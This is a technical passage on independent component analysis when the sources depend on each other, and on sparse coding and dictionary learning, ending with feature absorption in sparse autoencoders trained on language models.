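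The problem shrinks slowly as the sample grows. In simulations with up to 252 noise dimensions and between 400 and 25,600 points, Grozavescu and Girolami found that the lowest kurtosis along any direction in pure noise was about −6.36√(d/n) for n points in d dimensions, as long as it stayed well above −2, the lowest possible value. Two equal clusters whose means are two standard deviations apart have a true kurtosis of −0.5. By this formula, pure noise in 100 dimensions needs about 16,000 points before even its most clustered-looking direction looks less clustered than that.

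Testing a direction on held-out data reveals the error but may not correct it. When Grozavescu and Girolami added irrelevant noise coordinates to clustered data, the direction found by an unrestricted search had a kurtosis near zero on new points. With a large enough validation set, the true direction ranked above the false one, but the search had never produced the true direction as a candidate.

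Searching for high kurtosis produces a different artefact. In high dimensions, projecting the data onto a direction through one extreme observation gives that observation a large value and all the others small ones. A single outlying point is a cluster with p = 1/n, so by the two-cluster formula its kurtosis can reach about n − 5, or 995 for a thousand points. In one of Grozavescu and Girolami's checks with 256 dimensions, the direction through the largest observation had a sample kurtosis of 88 where the true value was zero. In 1999 Hyvärinen, Jaakko Särelä and Ricardo Vigário described the same effect in brain recordings as "spikes and bumps". Given too few samples, ICA returned components that were nearly zero except at a single moment. The spike widens into a bump when neighbouring time points are correlated, and either can easily be mistaken for a brief burst of brain activity.

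An unusual projection may exist even if no practical algorithm can find it. Huang and colleagues characterise exactly which projections of Gaussian noise can be found by a broad class of algorithms, including common gradient-based methods, when the number of samples per dimension tends to a constant a. Their conditions imply that, ignoring the sign of the projected values, every distribution these algorithms can find is within 1/√a standard deviations of the Gaussian one, measured by the root-mean-square distance the values would have to move. With 100 samples per dimension, that is a tenth of a standard deviation. A larger departure in a big dataset would be hard to explain as the result of such an algorithm searching through Gaussian noise.

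## Dependent sources: which dependence ICA tolerates

When speakers take turns, their voices are dependent, but the positions of the microphones still determine a true mixing matrix A. ICA finds A only if the distribution of the data determines it and ICA's contrast function is highest when the outputs are the true sources. For some kinds of dependence, the data determine A, but the contrast is higher for other outputs.

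### Conditions weaker than independence

The table lists four conditions on sources with mean zero, from the strictest to the weakest. Each condition implies the ones below it.

| Condition | What it requires | Example that fails the stricter conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | The other sources give no information about a source | – |
| Mean independence | All the other sources together do not change a source's expected value | Two voices that take turns |
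| Pairwise mean independence | No single other source changes a source's expected value | Two random signs and their product |
| Uncorrelatedness | No source helps to predict another linearly | A Gaussian variable z and z² − 1 |

The voices are at least approximately mean independent. When one voice is loud, the other is probably quiet, but air pressure swings above and below its average about equally, so the expected value of the quiet voice is still zero. Similarly, in financial returns, other information may help predict the size of a price change but hardly its direction.

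The product s₃ = s₁s₂ of two random signs s₁ and s₂ is independent of each sign separately, but the two signs together determine it. The three variables are therefore pairwise mean independent but not mean independent. The textbook *Introduction to Machine Learning* (2024) notes that this can't happen to ICA's outputs when the ICA model is true, because outputs that are pairwise independent are then mutually independent. The model is false for the three signs, whose joint values are four points at the corners of a tetrahedron. An analyst who checked the outputs two at a time would find no dependence.

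Pairwise mean independence has to hold in both directions. If z is uniform between −1 and 1, z and z² meet this condition in only one direction. Knowing z² doesn't change the expected value of z, since z and −z are equally likely, but knowing z determines z².

The conditions differ in which cross-cumulants they set to zero. For two uncorrelated sources of unit variance with excess kurtoses κ₁ and κ₂, a projection w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ with w₁² + w₂² = 1 has excess kurtosis

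w₁⁴κ₁ + w₂⁴κ₂ + 6w₁²w₂²c + 4w₁³w₂E[s₁³s₂] + 4w₁w₂³E[s₁s₂³]

where c = E[s₁²s₂²] − 1 is the cross-cumulant. Pairwise mean independence removes the last two terms, because E[s₁³s₂] = E[s₁³E(s₂ | s₁)] = 0. It leaves c free, so the sources may be large at the same times or at different times. Independence sets c to zero as well.

Geert Mesters and Piotr Zwiernik introduced this way of relaxing ICA in *Non-Independent Components Analysis* (2022). Their weaker conditions let more cumulants be non-zero. Of the 70 distinct fourth-order cumulants of five sources, independence allows 5 to be non-zero, mean independence allows 15, and pairwise mean independence allows 50.

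### The identifiability theorem

*Beyond independent component analysis* (Ribot, Seigal and Zwiernik, 2025) proved that pairwise mean independence is enough for identifiability in all but exceptional cases. If x = As, where A is invertible and the sources are pairwise mean independent and "sufficiently general", the distribution of x determines A up to the order, sign and scale of its columns.

We can see why by turning a direction in the whitened data slightly from s₁ towards s₂, which changes the kurtosis by 4E[s₁³s₂] times the angle, to first order. Under pairwise mean independence this is zero, so the n source directions are n perpendicular stationary points of the kurtosis. Most distributions have no such set. Ribot and colleagues had shown in earlier work that those that do normally have only one, so finding it gives A. The same argument works for cumulants of order three or higher.

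The theorem's exceptions are simple at low orders. The third-order cumulants determine A if and only if at most one source has zero skewness. The fourth-order cumulants determine it if and only if all the sources have different kurtoses. A short calculation explains the second rule. Let u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 and v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2. Then

E[u³v] = (κ₁ − κ₂)/4

and E[uv³] has the same value. If the kurtoses are equal, both vanish, and u and v meet the fourth-order conditions just as well as the true sources do.

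This affects even independent sources. Two independent uniform sources are pairwise mean independent, but so are their sum and difference. Ordinary ICA can distinguish the two pairs because it also requires c to be zero, which is true only of the sources. A method that drops this requirement can handle more kinds of dependence, but it can no longer use fourth-order cumulants to separate two independent sources with the same distribution.

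Spherical data, such as points spread evenly around a circle, are a more serious exception. Like white Gaussian data, they have the same distribution after every rotation, so no statistic can identify the original axes. Their coordinates are mean independent along any set of perpendicular axes. In ordinary ICA this problem arises only for Gaussian sources, since a spherical distribution with independent coordinates must be Gaussian. Once we allow dependence, A may not be identifiable even if the sources are non-Gaussian.

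Ribot and colleagues also proved that their condition can't be weakened much. If every source is mean independent of every other except for one ordered pair, no single cumulant tensor (the array of all cumulants of one order) determines A, again apart from exceptional cases. With two sources, for example, the remaining condition makes only one of the true axes a stationary direction of the cumulant. But the cumulant has at least two stationary directions, where it is highest and lowest, and they are usually not perpendicular. An analyst could take either as the first axis and add a perpendicular one, and both solutions would meet the condition.

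This result applies to one order at a time. The true axis is stationary at every order, but the false one generally moves when the order changes, so an analyst might still tell them apart by combining several orders.

### Identifiable sources that ICA misses

Ordinary ICA maximises a contrast. When the sources are dependent, this is a different problem from finding a perpendicular set of stationary points.

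Pairwise mean independence guarantees that the true sources are a stationary point of the likelihood for every assumed source density. The condition for a stationary point was E[ψ(sᵢ)sⱼ] = 0, where ψ is the score function of the assumed density. If sⱼ has mean zero for every value of sᵢ, this expectation is zero for any ψ. Conversely, it is zero for every ψ only if sⱼ is mean independent of sᵢ. Dependence usually makes the stationary points change with the choice of contrast, and pairwise mean independent sources are the only exception.

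A stationary point may still be a minimum, or a local maximum that is lower than another one. Suppose that an algorithm maximises the sum of the squared kurtoses of two outputs. Expanding this sum for a small rotation shows that the true sources are a local maximum if

κ₁² + κ₂² > 3c(κ₁ + κ₂)

and a local minimum if the inequality is reversed. Independent sources satisfy it as long as at least one kurtosis is non-zero. Ribot and colleagues describe the true axes as local maxima under pairwise mean independence in general, but their argument needs the cross-cumulant to be small.

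One of their examples shows what can happen when sources are not pairwise mean independent. Let s₁ be Gaussian and s₂ = (s₁² − 1)/√2, so that the data lie on a parabola and s₁ determines s₂. The fourth-order cumulants still meet the conditions, and the kurtoses are 0 and 12, so these cumulants determine A. The cross-cumulant is 4. Along the two diagonals the kurtosis is 9, so the sum of squares is 81 + 81 = 162, compared with 0 + 144 = 144 for the true sources. An algorithm that maximises this sum over both outputs together will therefore return the diagonals. An algorithm that first extracts the direction with the highest kurtosis will find s₂ and then s₁.

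Ribot and colleagues tested how much dependence ICA tolerates in a simulation with two sources and a million samples. They combined an independent pair, with weight 1 − α, and a dependent but pairwise mean independent pair, with weight α. The dependent pair filled the diamond |z₁| + |z₂| ≤ 1 with a density proportional to |z₂|. FastICA, JADE (an ICA algorithm based on fourth-order cumulants) and a gradient method that enforced full independence all recovered the mixing matrix A for small α and failed from α = 0.6. Their own algorithm, which enforces only pairwise mean independence, succeeded throughout. The exact cumulants of these sources show that the sum of squared kurtoses is largest along the true axes up to about α = 0.71, so this contrast alone doesn't fully explain the threshold of 0.6.

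The new algorithm's objective has many local optima, and the number of random starting points it needed grew roughly as 10ⁿ⁻² for n sources. At that rate, five sources require about a thousand starts and ten require a hundred million. With 25 starts, the algorithm failed with five sources. The weaker condition may also make little difference in practice. On one EEG recording, some ICA solutions satisfied it almost as well as the new algorithm's did.

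### Two sources with a shared scale

A small example shows exactly when ICA abandons the true sources. Let

s₁ = σε₁ and s₂ = σε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are independent random signs and σ is a positive scale that both sources share. The scale is independent of the signs, with E[σ²] = 1 and E[σ⁴] = m. Since the variance of σ² can't be negative, m is at least 1, and it equals 1 only when the scale is constant. The sources are then independent. For any larger m, they are dependent because they always have the same absolute value, but they remain mean independent.

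Each source has fourth moment m and hence excess kurtosis m − 3. The normalised sum u = (s₁ + s₂)/√2 is zero when the signs differ, which happens half the time. Otherwise u is √2σ or −√2σ, and its fourth power is 4σ⁴. The fourth moment of u is therefore 2m, and its excess kurtosis is 2m − 3. The difference v = (s₁ − s₂)/√2 has the same distribution.

| m | Excess kurtosis of each source | Excess kurtosis of sum and difference | Larger in absolute value |
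|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2 | −1 | Sources |
| 1.5 | −1.5 | 0 | Sources |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | Tie |
| 2.5 | −0.5 | 2 | Sum and difference |
| 3 | 0 | 3 | Sum and difference |
| 4 | 1 | 5 | Sum and difference |

For an ICA algorithm that maximises squared kurtosis, the global maximum is therefore at the sources when m is below 2 and at their sum and difference when m is above 2. When m is between 2 and 3, the sources are still a local maximum, so a search that starts close enough will converge to them. When m is above 3, they are a local minimum.

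The threshold is easier to interpret if the scale can be zero some of the time. Suppose both sources are silent at the same moments and active a fraction p of the time, with constant scale when active. Then m = 1/p, and ICA switches when the sources are silent more than half the time.

The sum u and the difference v are never both non-zero, because u is non-zero only when the signs of s₁ and s₂ agree and v only when they differ. A plot of s₁ against s₂ is an X with u and v as its arms. Someone who saw only the plot might well prefer to describe the data with u and v. Choosing an arm at random and then a position on it generates exactly the same distribution. We call s₁ and s₂ the true sources only because we know we generated the data from them.

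The identifiability theorem doesn't settle the matter either, because its fourth-order version excludes sources with equal kurtoses, as these two have. Both pairs of axes are pairwise mean independent for every m.

### Heavy and light tails under a shared scale

The result depends on the signs having very light tails. Replace them with independent symmetric variables of unit variance and fourth moment k, which is 1 for random signs, 1.8 for uniform variables, 3 for Gaussian ones and 6 for Laplace ones. Each source now has excess kurtosis km − 3, and the cross-cumulant is m − 1. Along a direction at angle θ from the first source, the excess kurtosis is

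km − 3 + ½m(3 − k) sin² 2θ

The sign of 3 − k determines whether the kurtosis rises or falls as we turn away from the sources.

- If k is above 3, the kurtosis is positive everywhere and highest along the true sources. Maximising kurtosis, or its square, returns them for any m, however strongly the shared scale makes them depend on each other.
- If k is exactly 3, the kurtosis is the same in every direction. For Gaussian ε, the data are spherical and no method can find the sources.
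- If k is below 3, the kurtosis is lowest along the true sources. Minimising kurtosis returns them for any m, but maximising its square does so only while m is below 4/(k + 1).

For uniform variables this last threshold is 1.43. For variables that are close to Gaussian it is close to 1, so even slight variation in the shared scale makes squared-kurtosis ICA switch. How much dependence ICA tolerates therefore depends on how non-Gaussian the sources are once we remove the shared scale.

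Hyvärinen and Shimizu, in *A quasi-stochastic gradient algorithm for variance-dependent component analysis*, explain the conflict in similar terms. The signal inside the envelope has light tails, but the changing envelope gives the source heavier ones, so a search for maximal non-Gaussianity has two incompatible goals. They simulated ten sources with light-tailed signals and one shared random scale, using 3,000 to 30,000 samples. Neither the kurtosis nor the tanh version of FastICA recovered any of the sources. The formula explains the kurtosis result. With their settings, k is 1.125 and m is about 2.92, so each source has an excess kurtosis of only about 0.3, while an even mixture of all ten has about 5.2.

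Hyvärinen and Shimizu's algorithm fits the fourth-order moments and leaves the cross-moments free. It recovered about 98% of the sources with 5,000 or more samples. The moments alone can't explain this, because all ten sources have the same kurtosis and rotating any two of them by 45 degrees would fit the moments equally well. Something about the search must have led it to the true axes, but the paper doesn't discuss what.

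### Sources with dependent variances

The shared scale is a special case of a model in which each source is the product of an activity level and an underlying signal, sᵢ = vᵢzᵢ. The signals zᵢ are independent of each other and of all the activity levels, but the activity levels may depend on each other in any way. In the shared-scale example the activity levels are identical, and in a conversation one speaker's level is high when the other's is low. These sources are pairwise mean independent, because the activity levels give no information about the sign of zᵢ.

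*Estimating Functions for Blind Separation When Sources Have Variance Dependencies* (Kawanabe and Müller, 2005) showed that most ICA algorithms remain consistent for such sources under mild conditions. If the activity levels are held fixed, the sources are independent and differ from the underlying signals only in scale, so the equations that an ICA algorithm solves hold on average for the true mixing matrix A. This is true for every possible course of the activity levels, so it is also true after averaging over them. According to a footnote, mean independence is enough for this step.

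Their consistency is local, meaning that with enough data the algorithm's equations have a solution near the true A. The equations may have other solutions, and the algorithm may converge to one of those. At the time, nobody had proved that the model was identifiable. The theorem of Ribot and colleagues now covers it, except in cases such as equal kurtoses.

Kawanabe and Müller tested the algorithms on five sources with 10,000 samples and 100 repetitions. In two of the tests, all five sources shared one activity level, which rose and fell as a sine wave. The table gives the median error on a scale from 0 (perfect separation) to 40.

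| Algorithm | Heavy-tailed (Laplace) signals | Light-tailed signals |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, tanh | 0.39 | 26.5 |
| Maximum likelihood, cubic | 28.4 | 0.14 |
| FastICA, tanh | 0.48 | 27.0 |
| FastICA, cubic | 0.87 | 26.7 |
| JADE | 0.84 | 26.5 |

The rules for the shared scale explain most of this pattern. For Laplace signals, the true sources have the highest kurtosis, and every algorithm finds them except cubic maximum likelihood, which assumes a light-tailed density and so favours low fourth moments. Only cubic maximum likelihood finds the true sources when the signals are light-tailed, because those sources have the lowest kurtosis.

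JADE and FastICA are supposed to handle both kinds of tail, but the light-tailed test happens to lie almost exactly at the threshold for two sources. Its settings give k = 1.125 and m ≈ 1.86, and the threshold is m ≈ 1.88. The excess kurtosis is about −0.91 along each source and +0.84 along the sum or difference of two. Along an even mixture of all five it is +1.9, so FastICA's kurtosis contrast is higher there than at the true sources, which are only a local maximum.

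Further runs by Kawanabe and Müller fit this explanation. With 200,000 samples, JADE separated the sources in 92 of 100 runs. With 50,000 samples, cubic FastICA succeeded in all 100 runs when it started from the true matrix. They attribute the original failures to small samples and local optima, but for FastICA with kurtosis, the calculation suggests more data would not help a search from a random starting point.

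Real speech was much easier to separate. Kawanabe and Müller mixed a recording of one person counting to ten in English with one of another person counting in Spanish at the same time, and edited the pauses until the activity levels had a correlation of 0.65. Maximum likelihood with tanh had a median error of 0.03, where the maximum for two sources is 4. In a second test, with two Japanese recordings whose activity levels had a correlation of 0.74, the error was 0.01. The method works here because tanh maximum likelihood assumes heavy-tailed sources, and speech has heavy tails. Kawanabe and Müller conclude that ICA's success with speech doesn't depend on the speakers being active at different times.

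When activity levels change slowly, an algorithm can also use the order of the samples. In one of Kawanabe and Müller's tests, the sources' overall distribution looked Gaussian because the varying activity cancelled out the light tails of the signals. Every algorithm based on non-Gaussianity had a median error above 8. Aapo Hyvärinen and Jarmo Hurri's 2004 algorithm, which uses correlations between squared outputs at neighbouring times, had an error of 0.5. But it failed when all five sources shared the same activity level, because it needs the levels to vary differently from source to source.

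### Correlated sources and small violations

If the sources are correlated, even the weakest condition in the hierarchy fails. In *Simultaneous Estimation of Non-Gaussian Components and their Correlation Structure*, Sasaki, Gutmann and colleagues (2015) generated two heavy-tailed sources with a correlation of 0.499. Maximum-likelihood ICA returned components with a correlation of 0.01, although its outputs were not constrained to be uncorrelated. A model that allowed for correlated sources returned components with a correlation of 0.472. Sasaki and colleagues point out that using the outputs of ordinary ICA to study correlations between sources would be meaningless.

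The components may still be close to the sources. In whitened data, the correlation between two projections is the cosine of the angle between their directions. Sources with a correlation of 0.5 are therefore 60 degrees apart, but an algorithm that whitens must return directions 90 degrees apart. At best, it misses each source by 15 degrees, so each output still has a correlation of 0.97 with its source. ICA may thus recover recognisable sources even though its outputs are uncorrelated and the sources are not.

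Schell (2023), in *A Robustness Analysis of Blind Source Separation*, observes that there has been little rigorous study of whether small violations of the assumptions always lead to small errors, and constructs an ICA method for which they do. The method describes a signal by averages of integrals along its path, up to third order, and looks for the linear map that makes certain matrices of these averages diagonal. The matrices are exactly diagonal for the true sources if the sources are independent and their means don't change over time. Schell uses the same averages to define a distance between signals. If the mixing is linear and the source lies within a small distance r of one with exactly diagonal matrices, the off-diagonal part is at most a constant times √r. Schell uses this result to derive explicit bounds on the error of the recovered map, which also cover slightly nonlinear mixing.

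These guarantees apply to Schell's method, not to FastICA or Infomax. Squared-kurtosis ICA has no comparable guarantee once the dependence is large. In the shared-scale example with random signs, its estimate stays exact as m rises from 1, then jumps by 45 degrees at m = 2.

### Independent groups of dependent sources

Sometimes the sources form groups, with arbitrary dependence inside each group and none between groups. Two pairs of people talking at separate tables might be an example. In 1998 Cardoso proposed treating each group as a single multidimensional source. He called the method multidimensional ICA, and it is also known as independent subspace analysis.

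The data then can't determine the individual columns of A. If we apply any invertible linear map to the sources in one group and its inverse to the corresponding columns of A, the data are unchanged, and the transformed group is still independent of the others. The data can determine at most the subspace spanned by each group's columns.

For this subspace to be unique, the groups must be irreducible, meaning that no linear map splits a group into smaller independent parts. Otherwise, four independent sources could form two pairs in three ways. Harold Gutch and Fabian Theis proved in 2007 that the division into irreducible groups is unique if the data contain no independent Gaussian component. Comon's theorem for non-Gaussian sources is the special case where every group has one member.

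Ordinary ICA can often find the groups without knowing that they exist. Let a be a unit-variance projection of one group and b a projection of another. Because the groups are independent, the addition rule for fourth-order cumulants applies, and the excess kurtosis of a cos φ + b sin φ is

κ(a) cos⁴ φ + κ(b) sin⁴ φ

Since cos⁴ φ + sin⁴ φ is less than 1 unless φ is a multiple of 90 degrees, a mixture of two groups has a smaller absolute kurtosis than the larger of |a| and |b|, unless both kurtoses are zero. The direction with the largest absolute kurtosis must therefore lie inside one group. After we remove it, the remaining groups are still independent, so the same argument applies to the next direction. With unlimited data, an algorithm that finds the best direction at every step will return outputs that each belong to a single group, as long as it doesn't run out of directions with non-zero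 kurtosis. The analyst can then group the outputs by checking which ones are dependent.

For example, when data are spread evenly through a triangular prism, the position along the prism's length is a uniform source, independent of the position within the triangular cross-section. After whitening, the excess kurtosis is −1.2 along the length and −0.6 in every direction within the cross-section. ICA with kurtosis therefore finds the lengthwise direction first, but its choice of axes within the cross-section is arbitrary, as with the three clusters on a triangle.

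Some versions of independent subspace analysis make the groups part of the model. Sasaki and colleagues describe a version by Hyvärinen and Patrik Hoyer from 2000, in which the analyst fixes the groups in advance and assumes that the components in each group have dependent variances. A wrong choice of groups can make the components harder to identify, so Sasaki and colleagues estimate the pattern of dependence from the data.

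*Cumulant Tensors in Partitioned Independent Component Analysis* (Garrote-López and Stephenson, 2024) studies independent groups with the cumulant methods that Mesters and Zwiernik used for other kinds of dependence. The axes within a group are also identifiable if its sources are pairwise mean independent and have different kurtoses, because the theorem of Ribot and colleagues then applies to the group. In the shared-scale example, giving ε₁ and ε₂ different fourth moments would make the axes identifiable.

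## Sparse coding when features co-occur or nest

When sources depend on each other, an ICA contrast can be higher at the wrong axes than at the true ones. Sparse coding can fail similarly when features tend to occur together, because the dictionary that minimizes reconstruction error plus the sparsity penalty may not contain the features themselves.

### The cheapest description

For any data, the pseudo-true solution of sparse coding is the dictionary with the lowest average loss when each data point gets the code that minimizes its loss. The loss is the squared reconstruction error plus λ times a penalty that the analyst chooses. The usual choice is the L1 penalty, which sums the absolute values of the coefficients. The L0 penalty counts the active atoms. SAE researchers also write "L0" for the average number of active atoms per input.

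Neither penalty measures dependence. Bénichou and Saito, in *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations*, show this with two independent uniform variables, like the sources in the two-microphone example. Suppose we whiten the data and allow only two perpendicular atoms that reconstruct every point exactly. With the true sources as coefficients, the average L1 penalty is 1.73. Rotating the atoms by 45 degrees lowers it to 1.63. Minimising the L1 penalty therefore returns two equal mixtures of the sources, whereas minimising dependence returns the sources themselves.

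### Conditions for recovering the true atoms

Suppose the sparse model is true, so every data point is a sum of at most k of m atoms. Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, proved that the dictionary is unique under two conditions. The atoms must satisfy the spark condition, which means no two different codes with at most k active atoms give the same data point. The data must also include enough points from every set of k atoms. If we draw k + 1 random points from each set, then with probability one, any other dictionary of m atoms that reconstructs the data equally sparsely has the same atoms, up to order, sign and scale.

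When each point combines two atoms (k = 2), the points that use atoms a and b fill a plane, and any other dictionary that fits the data with two atoms per point must have a pair that spans the same plane. The plane of a and b meets the plane of a and c only along a, so the planes together determine the atoms. Ten atoms form 45 pairs, and 135 points, three per pair, are enough. But an SAE with 16,384 atoms and 20 active at a time has about 10⁶⁶ possible sets of active atoms, so no dataset could include them all.

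Not all of the sets are necessary. Garfinkle and Hillar (2016), in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation*, require only that the sets containing a given atom have no other atom in common, and that every atom belongs to the same number of sets. If we arrange ten atoms in a circle, the ten pairs of neighbours satisfy both conditions. Their theorem also covers noise, where the error in the atoms is proportional to the noise level, and dictionaries that are somewhat too large. If the analyst uses 12 atoms for the circle, the theorem still guarantees that they include at least eight of the true ones.

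These results show that a sufficiently sparse exact solution must be the true one, but not that minimising the usual objective will find it. In *Sparse and spurious*, Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach (2014) prove that the L1 objective has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, even with noise and outliers. Without noise, the distance between the two shrinks with λ. The theorem assumes that the true atoms are nearly perpendicular, that every set of k atoms is equally likely to be active, and that the coefficients and their signs are uncorrelated. The objective may have other local minima, including lower ones.

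| Condition | Result that uses it | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| No two sparse codes give the same point | Hillar and Sommer | Linearly dependent atoms, whatever their timing |
| Data from every set of k atoms | Hillar and Sommer | Features that never occur together, or never apart |
| The sets containing an atom share no other atom | Garfinkle and Hillar | A feature that never occurs without another |
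| All sets of k atoms equally likely | Gribonval and colleagues | Pairs that co-occur more often than other pairs |
| Uncorrelated signs | Gribonval and colleagues | Features that are only ever positive |

Dependence between coefficient sizes is harmless here. In one example from Gribonval and colleagues, the sizes are always the same list of numbers in random order, so knowing one restricts the others. Dependence between atoms in whether they are active does cause trouble. Language-model features almost certainly have this kind of dependence, and SAEs with a ReLU also violate the sign condition, because their coefficients can't be negative.

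### The spike process

Sparsity and independence can conflict even when the features are as sparse as possible. The spike process generates vectors of n numbers in which one entry, chosen at random, is 1 and the rest are 0. The original coordinates give the sparsest description, with one active coefficient per vector. But they are dependent, because a spike in one coordinate rules out a spike in any other.

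Bénichou and Saito showed that for n ≥ 5, two orthonormal bases make the coordinates least dependent, apart from reordering and sign changes. One is the original basis, and the other is its mirror image, in which a spike becomes one coefficient of 1 − 2/n and n − 1 coefficients of −2/n, all nonzero. The dependence is the same in both because each coordinate still takes one value with probability 1/n and another value the rest of the time, and the entropy of a discrete variable depends only on the probabilities of its values.

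If we allow any invertible linear map, the least dependent coordinates include the sum of all the entries, because that sum is always 1 and a constant is independent of everything. The table shows the results for n = 10.

| Basis | Mutual information (nats) | Average number of active coefficients |
|---|---|---|
| Original coordinates | 0.95 | 1 |
| Mirror image | 0.95 | 10 |
| The sum and nine original coordinates | 0.62 | 1.9 |
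| The sum, and the sum plus each of nine original coordinates | 0.62 | 10 |

The last two bases both give the least dependent coordinates of any invertible map, although one basis is nearly as sparse as the original and the other is completely dense. For n > 2, no linear map makes the coordinates independent.

For n = 3, centring the process removes the constant direction and leaves three points at the corners of an equilateral triangle, like the three tight clusters for which ICA gave no satisfactory solution. The least dependent orthonormal basis again consists of an altitude and the side perpendicular to it, plus the constant direction. Sparse coding with three atoms does better because its atoms don't have to be perpendicular, so it can point one at each corner and describe every point with a single active atom. No dictionary of unit-length atoms gives exact codes with a smaller L1 norm,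 since the L1 norm of an exact code is never less than the length of the data vector.

The conflict also depends on the spikes all having the same height. In *The Generalized Spike Process, Sparsity, and Statistical Independence*, Saito draws each spike's height from a Gaussian distribution, so it can be negative. Among orthonormal bases, the original coordinates are then the sparsest and have the highest total kurtosis, with each coordinate having an excess kurtosis of 3(n − 1). Saito conjectures that they are also the least dependent, but could not prove it.

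### Nested features

Features that occur together cause difficulty for sparse coding, but mutually exclusive features do not. The extreme case is a feature that never occurs without another. Suppose feature A occurs alone in 30% of the data, A and B occur together in 10%, and the remaining 60% of the data are zero, so B never occurs alone. The two features are perpendicular unit vectors, and each has coefficient 1 whenever it occurs.

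With one atom for A and one for B, the average number of active atoms is

0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5

If we replace the atom for B with one that points along A + B, the atom for A covers the cases of A without B, and the new atom covers A and B together. Each non-zero data point then needs only one atom, so the average number of active atoms falls to 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. Both dictionaries reconstruct the data perfectly, so the wrong one has the lower L0-penalized loss for any λ > 0.

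The L1 penalty gives the same ranking. The vector A + B has length √2, so a unit-length atom along it needs a coefficient of √2. The average penalty is 0.3 + 0.1 × √2 ≈ 0.44, compared with 0.5 for the true atoms.

The uniqueness theorems don't apply here because the only set of active atoms that includes B also includes A. The data lie along A or in the plane spanned by A and B, and there is no second plane whose intersection with the first would identify B. If the two features vary freely in strength, the L0 penalty is the same for any choice of second atom in that plane, but the L1 penalty is lower when the atom for B is tilted towards A.

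The sign of B also matters. Suppose that B is equally likely to be added to A or subtracted from it. Replacing the B atom with one along A + B lowers the L1 penalty when B is added, but raises it by more when B is subtracted, because A − B must then be written as 2A − (A + B). The average L1 penalty is 0.54 for this wrong dictionary and 0.5 for the true one, so minimising L1 selects the true atoms. The average L0 penalty is still lower for the wrong dictionary, at 0.45 compared with 0.5.

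Nesting need not be exact. Suppose that B sometimes occurs alone, and tilt its atom towards A by an angle θ. If we allow negative coefficients and require exact reconstruction, the L1 costs are

1/cos θ + 1 − tan θ for A and B together
1/cos θ + tan θ for B alone

For a small angle θ, the first penalty falls by about θ and the second rises by about θ. The true atoms therefore remain a local minimum only if B occurs without A at least as often as with it. If B occurs with A more often than without it, the best angle satisfies sin θ = 2r − 1, where r is the share of B's occurrences that include A. This angle is 30 degrees when r is 75% and reaches its maximum of 45 degrees, where the atom points along A + B, when r is about 85%.

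This threshold can affect independent features too. If A is active in more than half of the data, an independent feature B occurs with A more often than without it. A bias term, which adds a constant to every reconstruction, can reduce the problem by representing the average of A.

### Absorption in sparse autoencoders

*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) calls this effect feature absorption, because the atom for the specific feature absorbs the direction of the general one. The researchers first demonstrated it on artificial data with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions. An SAE with four atoms recovered all four features when they fired independently. The researchers then made one feature, active 5% of the time, fire only together with another that was active 25% of the time. The atom for the rarer feature then represented the sum of both, and the atom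 for the more common feature stopped firing whenever the rarer one was present. The other two atoms were unaffected.

An SAE can do this with a simple encoder. If the encoder for the first atom computes the component along A minus the component along B, it gives 1 for A alone and 0 for A and B together. The atom still points exactly along A, so someone who looks only at the dictionary would think that the SAE had recovered the general feature, and would miss that the atom doesn't fire when B is also present.

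Absorption was partial when the nesting was imperfect. When the rarer feature B occurred with the more common feature A 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, A's atom fired at 0.67 instead of 1.00 when both were present. The formula above would predict full absorption at 95%, but it allows negative coefficients. An SAE with a ReLU can't subtract A when B occurs alone, so tilting B's atom toward A leaves a reconstruction error in those cases.

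To look for absorption in a language model, Chanin and colleagues needed features whose correct values they knew, so they used the first letters of words. For each letter, they trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the model's activations. They compared each probe with the best-matching atoms of SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models, and found that no SAE did as well as the probes.

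One SAE had an atom that fired on most tokens beginning with S but not on "short". A different atom, which responded to variants of "short", fired on that word instead. Its cosine similarity with the S probe was only 0.12, about a fifth of the main atom's, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed about as much of the "starts with S" direction. Switching this atom off had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the letter. The effect disappeared when the researchers first removed the probe direction from the atom, so the model was using the absorbed component.

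They then counted such cases automatically. A token counts as an absorption if the probe classifies it correctly, all the main atoms for its letter are inactive, and a single other atom aligned with the probe clearly has the largest effect on the answer. The absorption rate is the fraction of correctly classified tokens that are absorptions. It was above zero in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and higher in SAEs that were wider or had fewer active atoms. Absorption also occurred in SAEs they trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B.

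The count leaves out partial absorption and absorption by several atoms together, so it probably underestimates the problem for first letters. Other features may be less affected, because spelling is an unusually strict hierarchy. A token for "short" always begins with S, whereas many related concepts only tend to occur together.

Definitions of absorption also differ. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) uses essentially the same one: the atom for a general concept fails to fire on part of a more specific concept. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, use the word for almost the opposite outcome, in which a general atom replaces the specific ones. They consider k related features that are active together, such as several kinds of fruit, each of which differs from a shared direction by a residual of size α. Under an L0 penalty, using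 only the shared direction is cheaper than using the k specific atoms when

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

In the formula, the shared direction lowers the penalty by (k − 1)λ because it uses k − 1 fewer active atoms, but it adds a squared error of kα². The threshold for λ is 2α² with two active features and approaches α² with many. In artificial data, the switch occurred within 15% of the predicted value in all 30 settings. A weak penalty can therefore make specific atoms absorb a general one, and a strong penalty can make a general atom replace the specific ones.

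### Too many or too few atoms

A dictionary with spare atoms gives sparse coding another way to save. Suppose that A and B are independent and each is active 30% of the time. Two true atoms give an average of 0.6 active atoms. A third atom for the combination A + B, which occurs 9% of the time, reduces this to 0.51. The L1 cost falls too, from 0.6 to about 0.55. Chanin and two other colleagues mention an example from earlier work by Till: an SAE might invent a "red triangle" atom in addition to "red" and "triangle". The features here don't even depend on each other. (Splitting also happens when a feature varies continuously, which is a separate problem.)

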